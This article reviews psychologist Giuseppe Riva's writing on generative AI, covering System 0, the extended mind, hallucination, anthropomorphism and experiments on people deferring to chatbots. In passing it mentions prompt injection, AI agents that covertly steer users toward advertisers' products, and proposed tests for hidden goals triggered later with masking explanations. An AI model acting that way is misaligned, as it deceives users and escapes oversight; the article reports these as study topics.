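# Giuseppe Riva on the psychological effects of generative AI and ChatGPT

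## Riva's writings on generative AI and the ideas behind them

Giuseppe Riva is an Italian psychologist who studies how digital technology affects the way people think, feel and interact. He is professor of general and cognitive psychology at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan, where he directs the Humane Technology Lab. The lab studies the psychological, legal, economic and philosophical sides of AI and robotics, according to its *The Laboratory*. Since 2024 Riva has written mostly about generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content on request. His main subject is the large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Riva holds that these systems lack human understanding but are changing how people think.

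Riva's main field is cyberpsychology, the study of how people interact with technology. It predates ChatGPT and has covered internet addiction, cyberbullying, computer games and virtual reality. Riva, Sajno and colleagues explain in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* that cyberpsychologists studying AI examine what people believe a system can do, how those beliefs affect their trust in it, and why many treat it as a social being even when they know it is a machine.

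Riva's most regular co-author is Brenda Wiederhold of the Virtual Reality Medical Center in California. They were writing together before they turned to AI, and the January 2024 issue of *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* has two of their joint papers on the metaverse, the idea of a shared virtual world. The journal's *Aims & Scope* page lists Wiederhold as editor-in-chief and Riva as European editor. Wiederhold was still editor-in-chief in July 2025, when she, Riva and Pietro Cipresso, a psychologist at the University of Turin, guest-edited an issue on "humane AI", roughly AI that serves human values and stays under human control.

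### The texts, 2024 to 2026

The first of the AI texts is hopeful. In early 2024, Dakanalis, Wiederhold and Riva published a five-page overview, *Artificial Intelligence: A Game-Changer for Mental Health Care*, in which they argued that AI could help clinicians diagnose and monitor mental disorders from patients' writing, speech and wearable sensors. They worried about biased data and patients becoming detached, and they wanted AI to complement human care, not replace it. The overview did not yet address how AI might affect the thinking of healthy people who use it every day.

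Generative AI became Riva's topic within months. In July 2024, Riva, Mantovani and colleagues proposed a framework in *Psychomatics* for comparing how people and language models learn and use language. They call the text a "Perspective", which in journals usually means an argued viewpoint rather than a report of new results. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024), a two-page piece published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October, made Riva's AI work widely known. Riva is its last author. It proposes "System 0" as a name for AI acting as a layer that selects and frames information before people start to think about it. The lead author, Massimo Chiriatti, had already introduced the name in 2021. *Prof. Riva publishes in Nature*, an announcement on the Humane Technology Lab's own site, calls the piece a "study" and the idea a "revolutionary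 theory", though "proposal" would be a better word for both.

Four more texts followed in 2025, plus a preprint (a paper posted before journal publication). In June, *System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) expanded the two-page proposal and added seven recommendations for combining human and artificial thinking, with Wiederhold joining as a co-author. It is described in its own text as a paper, and its DOI belongs to Riva and Wiederhold's journal. *Humane Artificial Intelligence* (Riva, Wiederhold and Cipresso, 2025) introduced the special issue with a call to build AI around human values and well-being; the medical database PubMed classes it as an editorial. In July, *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) compared AI systems to power grids and water pipes, which people stop noticing until they fail. *Digital "we"* (Riva, 2025), a fifteen-page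 theoretical article in *American Psychologist*, shifted the focus from individuals to groups and examined how social media and AI affect people's capacity to form shared intentions.

The preprint was *The Architecture of Cognitive Amplification*, in which Riva set out the "comfort-growth paradox", the claim that easy and agreeable AI removes the difficulty people need in order to develop. *Cognitive Systems Research* published it in 2026. The reference list of *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI in individuals and organizations, also includes a shorter 2026 paper on the same theme by Riva and the computer scientist Dino Pedreschi. In June 2026 Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, with Riva again as last author, took a darker view of System 0 in *Before You Think*. They use the term "cognitive colonization" for AI's ability to build outsiders' goals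 into a person's thinking, where they feel like the person's own.

The works listed are editorials, short proposals and theory, and none reports an experiment on what ChatGPT does to its users. Riva states at the end of the cognitive infrastructure paper that it analyses no dataset and includes no study with human participants. He illustrates his argument with three stories about invented people. Sarah stops in the middle of a presentation and realizes how long it has been since she finished a complex thought unaided. The others are a mayor whose online town forum rewards angry posts and an official who finds that poorer districts have worse AI tools. Riva then writes that these cases are "not isolated anecdotes but signals of a broader transformation". Invented cases may make that claim vivid, but they can't be signals of a transformation.

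The evidence in these texts comes almost entirely from other researchers' experiments, most of them designed to answer different questions. Ganapini and colleagues, for example, rely on research about satellite navigation, suggested email replies and story writing. This doesn't make the ideas wrong, and a good concept can help experimenters decide what to look for. But readers have to judge case by case whether such findings support the larger claims.

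Riva's group has started planning its own measurements. La Rocca, Longoni and colleagues (2026) propose two indices in *GRAIT*, a three-page project description with Riva as last author. One is meant to quantify the comfort-growth paradox, and the other a person's psychological readiness to face uncertainty. As of April 2026, validation of both indices was still at the planning stage.

The mental health overview, *Psychomatics*, the longer System 0 paper, the humane AI editorial and the GRAIT description all appeared in the journal that Wiederhold and Riva help to edit, and *Psychomatics*, by Riva and colleagues, was in the issue that the two had guest-edited. Editors often publish in their own journals, and the connection here is not hidden. Still, the pieces in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *American Psychologist* and *Cognitive Systems Research* had to be accepted by editors elsewhere, which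 is some reason to treat them as the more tested statements of Riva's views. They are also harder to obtain. The university's open repository has only the abstracts of the *Nature Human Behaviour* proposal and "Digital 'we'".

### Two systems, a notebook and a shopping list

Riva builds on three older ideas from psychology and philosophy, and most of his own concepts are hard to follow without them.

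The number in "System 0" comes from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002. Kahneman divided thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. (He took the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West.) A well-known puzzle about shop prices shows the two at work. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? For most people "10 cents" comes to mind at once, and that is System 1. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. System 2 can work it out properly: call the price of the ball $x$, so that the bat costs $x + 1.00$. Then

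$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10,$$

which gives $x = 0.05$, or 5 cents. The sum is easy. People get it wrong because the first answer feels right and checking takes effort, so they often don't check.

Systems 1 and 2 are names for kinds of mental process, not places in the brain. Some psychologists doubt that mental processes sort so neatly into two kinds. Ganapini and colleagues concede that the division is reductionist but defend it as practical, because researchers can easily turn it into experiments. That is a fair reason to use the division as a tool but a weaker reason to add another system, since anyone who doubts that Systems 1 and 2 are real units will also doubt System 0.

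Riva mainly takes from Kahneman the idea that intuition and deliberation both work on material that has already reached them. The puzzle gives two prices in full, so only the reasoning can go wrong. In ordinary life, something has usually selected the material beforehand, and Riva claims that AI now does much of the selecting.

The claim that AI might be part of a person's thinking, and not just an influence on it, has a different origin. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" that an outside object can be part of someone's mind. In their main example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the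 notebook, and goes there too.

We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the fact was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the fact was in his notebook. They rely on the parity principle, which holds that if something outside the head does a job we would count as thinking or remembering inside the head, its location is no reason to treat it differently. As Riva summarizes the conditions, the outside resource has to be constantly accessible and easy to retrieve information from, and the person has to accept what it supplies without stopping to check. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a library book he consults once a year does not.

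Riva and his co-authors use a later, looser version of the thesis from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who in 2015 replaced the yes-or-no test with a matter of degree. In his version, an object can be more or less integrated into a person's mental life along several dimensions, including how much information flows between the two, how reliable and durable the object is, how much the person trusts it, how well it fits that individual, and how much each changes the other. Otto's notebook rates well on trust and fit but less well on change, since paper doesn't adapt to its reader. The looser version suits AI, which adapts a good deal. But it also makes the thesis harder to refute, because a low score on one dimension no longer settles whether an object counts as part of the mind, and it leaves open how much integration is enough.

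Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, points out in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?* that the idea of the extended mind has had little effect on the daily practice of cognitive science, where very few researchers model people's notebooks as extensions of their minds. His colleague Julian Jara-Ettinger, a psychologist, suggests testing whether something extends the mind by asking whether removing it would leave a fundamentally different kind of mind. Writing does fairly well on this test, since nobody could work through the design of a rocket without it. But the test may be too broad, because some people couldn't think for long without a pacemaker, and hardly anyone counts a pacemaker as part of the mind. Evidence that a person's thinking depends on an object doesn't show that the object does any of the thinking. Several of Riva's claims require only that kind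 of dependence, but others, above all cognitive colonization, require more.

The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined cognitive offloading in 2016 as, in effect, doing something physical to reduce the mental effort of a task, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. The definition makes no claim about where the mind ends. Risko and Gilbert stress that people choose whether to offload based on their judgement of their own abilities, which can be wrong. A shopper who overrates their memory skips the list and forgets the eggs, while one who underrates it writes down items they would have remembered anyway. The unnecessary list matters little on one trip, but over the years the habit may give their memory less practice.

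The shopping list also shows how offloading differs from the extended mind. It counts as offloading because it reduces effort, but the shopper throws it away after shopping, so it is far less permanent than Otto's notebook. A reader can accept every finding about offloading and still completely reject Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis.

Ganapini and colleagues apply the idea to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates in its search results. A person who reads one has offloaded the work of going through websites and deciding which of them matter. Someone who writes a shopping list still decides what goes on it, whereas Google's system selects what goes into the summary before the reader has seen any of the pages.

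## Anthropomorphism and false statements in language models

Riva thinks Google's summaries involve no understanding of the pages behind them, even though they read as if someone had understood those pages. He and his co-authors give this lack of understanding as a reason for the "0" in System 0. Riva and colleagues argue this most fully in *Psychomatics*.

### What a model learns from text

The argument starts from the observation that a person can replace "x + x" with "2x" by recognizing the shapes alone, and the result holds whatever quantity x stands for. So a system can handle symbols correctly without knowing what they refer to, as long as its rules match how the symbols' meanings relate.

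Much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words. Riva and colleagues take this idea from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its "value" from its contrasts with other words. "Tree" means what it does partly because "bush" and "plant" mean something else. Saussure described two kinds of relation. Words combine in a sequence, as in "the black cat purrs", and they also call up words that aren't in the sentence, as "apple" calls up "fruit" and "sweet". A model can learn both kinds of relation from enough text, and they give it much of what it needs to produce fluent, relevant answers.

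People know these patterns too, but they also draw meaning from perception, which lets them tell a friendly dog from a wolf. Feeling changes what the word "dog" means to someone whom a dog once bit. Imagination lets people describe things that don't exist yet and then try to make them. The paper adopts the linguist Daniel Dor's view that a speaker gives the listener a sketch of an experience, which the listener rebuilds from their own memories. A model has no such memories. Its sentences may match a person's, but that doesn't show that the same process produced both.

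This conclusion is modest and hard to dispute, since a calculator and a child can both get 12 from 7 + 5. The stronger claim, that models don't understand what they write, also needs the premise that understanding requires perception or feeling. The paper supports that premise with the view that language is rooted in having a body. Someone who rejects that view can still accept the rest of the argument.

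### The cat on the mat

Riva and colleagues use a cat to explain hallucination, which is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Anyone who knows English knows what would make "The cat is on the mat" true. To find out whether it is true now, someone has to look. Suppose that the training text puts the cat on the floor 60% of the time and on the mat 10% of the time. A user asks where the cat is, and it happens to be on the mat. The model goes by the probabilities:

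$$P(\text{floor}) = 0.6 > P(\text{mat}) = 0.1$$

The model outputs "on the floor", which is false, in the same words it would use for a true answer. Chatbots often pick an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. That would produce the correct answer, "mat", one time in ten, but only by chance.

The example is simplified, because a model calculates its probabilities from the whole prompt. If the user has already said that the cat is on the mat, "mat" becomes by far the most likely answer. The 60% matters when nothing in the prompt settles the question. A person in another room can't see the cat either and would also do best to guess the floor, but they can say "I don't know, probably the floor." The example explains where the false answer comes from, but not why the model's guess is worded as a fact, which is what misleads people.

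### Three weak premises

One premise of *Psychomatics* was already wrong when it was published. ChatGPT and its main rivals use a design called the transformer, which relies on "attention", a calculation of how much each word should count in interpreting another. Self-attention relates words within one text, while cross-attention relates words in two texts, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Riva and colleagues match self-attention to Saussure's sequences and cross-attention to his associations. But the GPT, Llama and Qwen model families have no cross-attention layers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). "LLM" has mainly meant models of this type since ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and *Psychomatics* came out more than a year after that.

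The match is doubtful even for translation models. Cross-attention links words in one text to words in another, but "apple" can call up "fruit" when "fruit" appears in neither text. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without cross-attention at several sizes and found that both kinds improved comparably as they grew. If cross-attention carried the associations between words, the models without it should have done far worse. This doesn't undermine Riva's main argument, which only requires that models learn these associations somehow.

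The paper's summary table also describes models as unable to consult outside information after training. But many chatbots now search the web, and the paper's own text credits retrieval with reducing hallucination. In retrieval, software looks up relevant passages in a chosen collection and the model bases its answer on them, as Frisone, Pupillo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward clinical integration of generative AI in mental health*, a paper with Riva as last author. They cite evaluations of health information in which retrieval reduced hallucinations and made systems better at withholding an answer, as long as the collection was reliable. In the cat example, retrieval is like reading a note about where the cat is. The note may be out of date, and reading it doesn't involve checking the mat. Some models also process images, though, and a photograph of the mat is much closer to looking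 at it.

According to the same table, models cannot generate new meanings. If "new meanings" means new ideas, this is false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture is a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on it, said that the proof contains an entirely new construction.

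But the paper is mostly concerned with meaning that grows out of experience, and a proof is a poor test of that. Mathematical terms get much of their meaning from their relations to each other, so Saussure's kind of meaning should go furthest in mathematics. A model could find a new proof without ever having felt anything. However, if new meaning requires experience by definition, and models have no experience, then nothing a model writes could count against this reading.

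### The comparison with hypnosis

In a later paper, *Automatic Minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) offer an explanation for why language models state guesses as facts. They argue that models, like people under hypnosis, respond automatically. In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, and the habit of reading interferes. Hypnosis can increase this interference. A model likewise produces each piece of text in a single pass through its network, with no separate stage for deliberation.

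They also argue that hypnotized people and language models are both bad at checking themselves. Hypnotized people sometimes confidently report events that never happened. Both also depend heavily on the immediate context. A hypnotist's suggestion can override what a person knows, and a model will often build on a false premise in the prompt. Attackers exploit this through "prompt injection", slipping in instructions that override the original ones.

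The cat example leaves out poor self-checking. On this account, a model words a guess and a well-supported fact alike because it has no reliable way to distinguish them. The paper is inconsistent about how bad the problem is. According to its introduction, models have no supervisory system, but a later section describes some ability to monitor themselves, though it is poorly calibrated. The later version fits the evidence better, since the paper also reports that prompting a model to check its answers can significantly reduce errors.

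Riva and colleagues admit that the analogy has limits. A hypnotized person has a body, emotions and a lifetime of memories, and a model has none of these. They still claim that both show a "meaning gap", producing coherent words that only an observer can give meaning to. This is hard to believe of the hypnotized person, because someone whose arm feels heavy after the suggestion "your arm is heavy" has understood the suggestion. They explain the gap by saying that hypnosis can suppress perception and feeling, but they also describe hypnotized people who experience a rubber hand as their own and show physical stress when someone threatens it, which looks like increased feeling.

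Hypnosis is also a weak basis for explaining other phenomena. The effects of suggestion are well established, but researchers still disagree about many features of how people respond to it, according to the hypnosis entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS).

The comparison with hypnosis suggests some tests. A cue can make people act on a post-hypnotic suggestion well after the session, and they can then invent a reason for what they did. Riva and colleagues propose looking for similar patterns in AI, such as goals that show up only after a trigger and explanations that hide the real cause. They don't run these tests, and safety researchers could design them without knowing anything about hypnosis. Still, a list of ways people act purposefully without knowing why may be a useful place to start.

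### Researchers who borrow and users who believe

Comparisons like this risk "conceptual borrowing", which *Psychomatics* itself warns researchers against. The term, from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre, means describing AI in psychological terms without firm grounds. For example, a model may pass a written test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *Artificial Intelligence and the Illusion of Understanding* (Marchetti, Manzi and colleagues, 2025), a review that Riva co-wrote, questions how far such results compare with the human ability, because language is only one part of how that ability develops in people.

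Riva's papers don't always follow the advice. In *Psychomatics*, Riva and colleagues study how models "perceive, learn, remember" and conclude that models "can comprehend" linguistic patterns. The term "hallucination" is also borrowed from human perception, but a model that predicts the wrong text isn't perceiving anything.

Anthropomorphism among users is a separate problem. It means attributing human mental qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A user who believes that ChatGPT is fond of them is reacting to a conversation, not misapplying a scientific concept. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (February 2026) suggests that many users sincerely hold such beliefs, and treats whether they are right as an open scientific question. Riva is more certain that they are wrong. In *Automatic Minds*, he and his co-authors write that users "inevitably" project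 understanding and even consciousness onto a model's output. They warn that forgetting this leads to automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine, and can lead to unhealthy attachments.

Experiments support only part of this. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate how conscious ChatGPT was, from 1 to 100. Participants also rated its capacity for twenty other mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear. In a separate task, they answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier human participants' answers, which let the researchers control it.

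About 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible score for consciousness, so the projection isn't inevitable, at least when researchers ask people directly. When ChatGPT's advice disagreed with them, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more general trust in it (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match), but they were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). Participants who thought it more intelligent were more likely to take its advice, while those who thought it more capable of experience were slightly less likely to. Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs without changing them, so they can't show that the beliefs caused anything. They also note that feelings may matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health.

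Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the chatbot's behavior instead. The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 interactions with it. For about half of them, hidden instructions made the chatbot more or less warm and more or less competent. For the others, the instructions changed how well it seemed to grasp the user's state of mind and how far it seemed to share their feelings. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points, while going from the least to the most warm raised it by only 0.6. Warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points, but competence had no clear effect on them. Seeming to grasp the user's state of mind raised trust by about half a point, but seeming to share their feelings didn't.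 The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, and it changed how the chatbot behaved without directly changing whether people believed it had a mind.

A larger experiment did measure decisions. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 2,400 people in six countries chatbots that varied in how humanlike their style and warmth were. Users found the most humanlike version more human and sent it more messages, but in a game with a reward at stake, they entrusted it with almost exactly as much as the least humanlike one. The averages may hide differences between countries. Humanlike features raised reported trust in Brazil and one version lowered it in Japan, though the samples there were small.

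In their earlier survey of 1,100 people, three quarters rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious on a rating scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when describing in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They wrote about the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies. So people seem to rely on a chatbot for facts mainly because it appears capable, while its human manner does more to keep them talking and make them feel close to it.

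### Support for mental health chatbots

Feeling close to a chatbot matters most when people turn to it for comfort, and Riva's lab builds chatbots for that purpose. *SOCRATES* (Frisone, Pupillo and colleagues, 2025), again with Riva as last author, presents what its title calls a fine-tuned ChatGPT for mental health. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples. But in 2026 Frisone and colleagues cited *SOCRATES* as an example of a different method, a custom version of ChatGPT that draws on chosen documents. The difference matters to clinicians because they can read and correct the documents but not a model's internal numbers.

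The 2026 paper covers chatbots with bodies as well as text-only ones. The simplest has a still image, the next has a moving face on a screen, and the most advanced is a character in virtual reality. The paper calls contact with this last kind an "inter-entity experience", a sustained exchange that user and character build together. It also states that AI lacks intentionality and conscious awareness, and that it should support psychologists, not replace them.

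A chatbot can help people without understanding anything, just as a self-help book can. But a book doesn't need its reader to feel that someone is there, whereas Frisone and colleagues hope that presence and emotional resonance will deepen the chatbot's support. Those qualities encourage people to see a mind in it. *Automatic Minds* warns against mistaking a chatbot's simulated empathy for real companionship, and their clinical paper comes close to making that impression part of the method. Its description of "mutual influence" between user and character also gives the character a role that is hard to reconcile with Riva's account of what models lack.

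Human supervision partly reconciles the two positions. Riva and colleagues compare it to the therapist's role in hypnosis. Frisone and colleagues want clinicians to be able to stop the system, users to be notified that they are talking to AI, and patients to be screened for risk of harm from virtual reality. Notifying users may not do much alone, since the participants in the study by Kadambi and colleagues all knew that they were talking to AI and still found the warmer versions more human.

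Nobody yet knows whether the benefits justify the risk. Frisone and colleagues cite an evaluation of health chatbots in which only about 44% responded appropriately to prompts about suicide. They also know of no well-controlled trial in which virtual reality characters helped patients more than text did. A trial comparing the two should measure attachment as well as distress, since patients who feel better because a character seems to care may find the character hard to give up.

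## How AI filters information before people think, and why they trust it

People may use AI without thinking about it, as when they look for somewhere to eat. Riva told Communications of the ACM that his interest in AI's role in thinking began in Los Angeles, when he and a colleague both opened Google Maps to find a restaurant. Their phones showed very different lists because Google had tailored each map to the user's past behavior. They could still choose for themselves, but only from the restaurants each was shown.

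Chiriatti and colleagues call this filtering ahead of Systems 1 and 2 "System 0." Ganapini and colleagues explain that it is spread across all the AI systems a person uses, not confined to a particular app or device, and that it includes only what the person has the time and skill to take in. For example, Google's calculations about restaurants that never reached Riva's screen are not part of his System 0.

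### Three levels and the word "before"

In their 2026 account, Ganapini and colleagues describe System 0 at three levels, including the computational and the epistemic. At the computational level, software uses data about a person's behavior to arrange information in advance and keeps adjusting to what the person does next. The epistemic level concerns what the person gets to know, since software now selects what is relevant, such as which dozen restaurants to consider.

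The psychological level is the most demanding, because AI must count as part of the person's mind. The conditions are similar to those for Otto's notebook, in that the person must use the AI habitually, have it reliably available and accept its output automatically. Ganapini and colleagues also apply Heersmink's dimensions and argue that AI does well on several of them, because information flows both ways, the software adapts to the individual, and people often trust it. A full case of System 0 meets all three levels, but they treat System 0 as a matter of degree and accept that not all AI qualifies yet.

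The two maps easily fit the computational and epistemic levels. It is doubtful that they fit the psychological level, because well-integrated AI is supposed to go unnoticed, and Riva noticed that his map was a selection as soon as he looked at another phone.

The claim that System 0 comes before thinking also has a problem. Ganapini and colleagues write that software assesses relevance "before the user has even formulated a question". But Riva and his colleague were already wondering where to eat. ChatGPT is an even harder case for the claim. Someone who asks it whether to repair an old car or replace it has already noticed a problem, narrowed it to two options and put it into words, all of which involves Systems 1 and 2. Yet in the cognitive infrastructure paper Riva counts using ChatGPT as an example of System 0. Google's AI Overviews, the main example in the 2026 account, raise the same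 difficulty. Ganapini and colleagues list them among the things people encounter before any query, but Google shows an Overview only after someone has typed a query.

These examples would fit a looser reading of "before". ChatGPT answers before the car owner compares the repair bill with the price of a new car, and its answer may affect which costs they think of comparing. People often think in several stages, and AI can influence a later stage even if it had no part in the first. But a mechanic's advice also comes before the owner decides, so on this reading AI isn't doing anything new just by coming first. The strict reading does identify something distinctive, and it fits social media feeds, which choose posts for people who haven't asked for anything, but it excludes most of what people do with ChatGPT.

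### What Riva says about trust

Trust is one of Riva's conditions for AI to become part of the mind, and he thinks people also need it to benefit from AI at all. "You have to believe that the system will be able to help you," he told Communications of the ACM. An AI agent can sort through more options than a person has time for, and it may find one that suits them for a reason they had not considered. Riva adds that an agent could avoid the tricks companies use to steer buyers, such as pushing certain results up a list.

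Language models are expensive to build, and Riva worries that AI companies will take advertisers' money to have their agents steer users toward a product without telling them. He compares trust in AI to trust in a pocket calculator, which people rely on knowing they could do the sum themselves. A traveler could likewise search every flight, but at some point this takes so long that they leave it to the AI. Riva advises people to balance trust against checking more carefully the more a decision matters.

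This is sensible, but it's hard to follow when something has been left out. A traveler can check the price an agent quotes on the airline's website, but to find a cheaper flight that the agent omitted, they would have to repeat the search they were trying to avoid.

In a 2025 paper, Chiriatti, Riva and their colleagues also recommend that users be able to understand and direct AI's influence on them, and that AI challenge users instead of flattering them. According to Università Cattolica's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cognition*, Riva believes that System 0 could engage with System 2 and encourage people to use AI more critically. He contrasts it with an earlier "System Zero", which Neil Lawrence described as manipulative.

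These remedies conflict with the definition of AI as part of the mind, which depends partly on the person accepting its output automatically. A user who learns to question AI makes it less a part of their mind. Chiriatti and colleagues want AI to be a genuine extension of the mind and also want to preserve critical thinking, but they may have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

In a more general 2025 editorial on humane AI, Riva and colleagues argue that developers have often put efficiency ahead of people, which can reinforce biases, undermine autonomy and erode trust. They cite a study in which ChatGPT showed human-like biases, including overconfidence. They propose "human-centered" AI, with ethical principles, transparency and well-being built in from the start, and with psychologists and ethicists involved. This is more an aim than a method. They also treat lost trust as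 a harm, though users of an overconfident system might be better off trusting it less. Users need to match their trust to the system's reliability, which experiments suggest people find difficult.

### Experiments on cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. They treat AI as a "System 3", an outside reasoner that people can use alongside their own intuition and deliberation. Participants solved seven puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem, most of them with the option of asking ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

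The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot. The second had 485 and gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third had 450, and about half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles participants solved.

| Experiment | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
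|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| 3, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

(For the second experiment, the two ChatGPT columns cover only the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice.)

In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, averaging 77 rather than 65 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

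The 80% figure probably overstates surrender. Shaw and Nave had the chatbot give the wrong answers that intuition suggests, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. So some participants who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it without help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. That drop is still large, given that participants didn't open the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles.

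In the third experiment, reward and feedback raised the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Shaw and Nave always gave the two together, so their results can't show which one mattered. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Separate evidence suggests that feedback affects how much people trust AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 420 undergraduates five rounds of advice from an AI assistant. About half had a conversation with it, and the rest saw a one-line hint. In the last round, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. Among students who had conversations and found out after each round whether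 they were right, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the perfect one 38%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the team's earlier experiments, students trusted the assistant at first and lost that trust only when they saw it fail.

Riva's advice about balancing trust and checking is hard to follow with filtered lists, because people rarely get the feedback they would need. For example, someone who has a decent meal never finds out about the better restaurant that the map left out.

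Shaw and Nave suggest that designers could add confidence scores or other signs of uncertainty to AI answers. This might help with hallucination, if the system can detect when an answer is a guess. But it wouldn't reveal what the system leaves out, since a map could show a high confidence score for every place on it and still omit a restaurant.

### Whether surrender is ordinary deference

Ganapini and colleagues call the evidence for cognitive surrender rigorous but don't think it shows anything new. In their view, a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning is doing the same thing. They predict that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce much the same results. If AI differs only in scale, speed or availability, they argue, that difference of degree doesn't justify adding a third system.

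Shaw and Nave didn't include human advisers, so they can't rule this out. Jones and colleagues did in a further experiment with feedback, where participants trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65%. The human advisers were other participants, not doctors, and a recognized expert might have been trusted as much as the AI. So far this fits Ganapini and colleagues' argument, since people deferred to both, only more to AI. But elsewhere in their paper, Ganapini and colleagues cite a finding that AI amplifies people's biases more than other people do, and they take the larger effect as a sign of a different mechanism, which favors System 0. By the same standard, they can't dismiss greater deference to AI, which favors System 3, as only a difference of degree.

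Their better argument is that AI often acts before anyone consults it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a person faces a puzzle and decides whether to open a chatbot, whereas search rankings and feeds operate without that decision. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but less so of the theory. Shaw and Nave describe, but did not test, an "autopilot" route in which AI's output leads to a response with no human thinking, and they cite the 2024 System 0 proposal for it.

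Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, come closer to testing this. They asked people about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The AI's answers were almost always wrong. In one experiment with 853 people, the advice appeared on screen without being requested. When no money was at stake, "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 35% to 1%, and correct answers fell from 27% to 7%. In an earlier experiment, where people had to request the advice, "I don't know" responses fell from 32% to 2%.

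So it made little difference whether people had asked, which supports the claim that AI can sway people who never consult it. The result also suggests that experiments in which people consult AI are a better guide to AI in the background than Ganapini and colleagues allow. But the researchers chose the questions in both experiments, so neither could show whether AI affects which questions occur to people. That possible effect is the most original part of the System 0 idea. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, describes the idea as useful but "awaiting direct empirical validation". Riva proposes testing it by taking AI away from people who have become used to it.

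Ganapini and colleagues also call "System 3" a misnomer, because people can't surrender to part of their own mind. But Shaw and Nave place System 3 outside the self, so the objection is mostly to the word "system".

### Three outside views

Brooke-Wilson has a similar complaint about System 0. He told Communications of the ACM that he finds the concept interesting but would prefer a name like "System Beta", to make clear that it concerns something outside human cognition. The name matters because numbering AI alongside intuition and deliberation makes it sound like the same kind of thing, which Riva denies when he says that AI doesn't understand.

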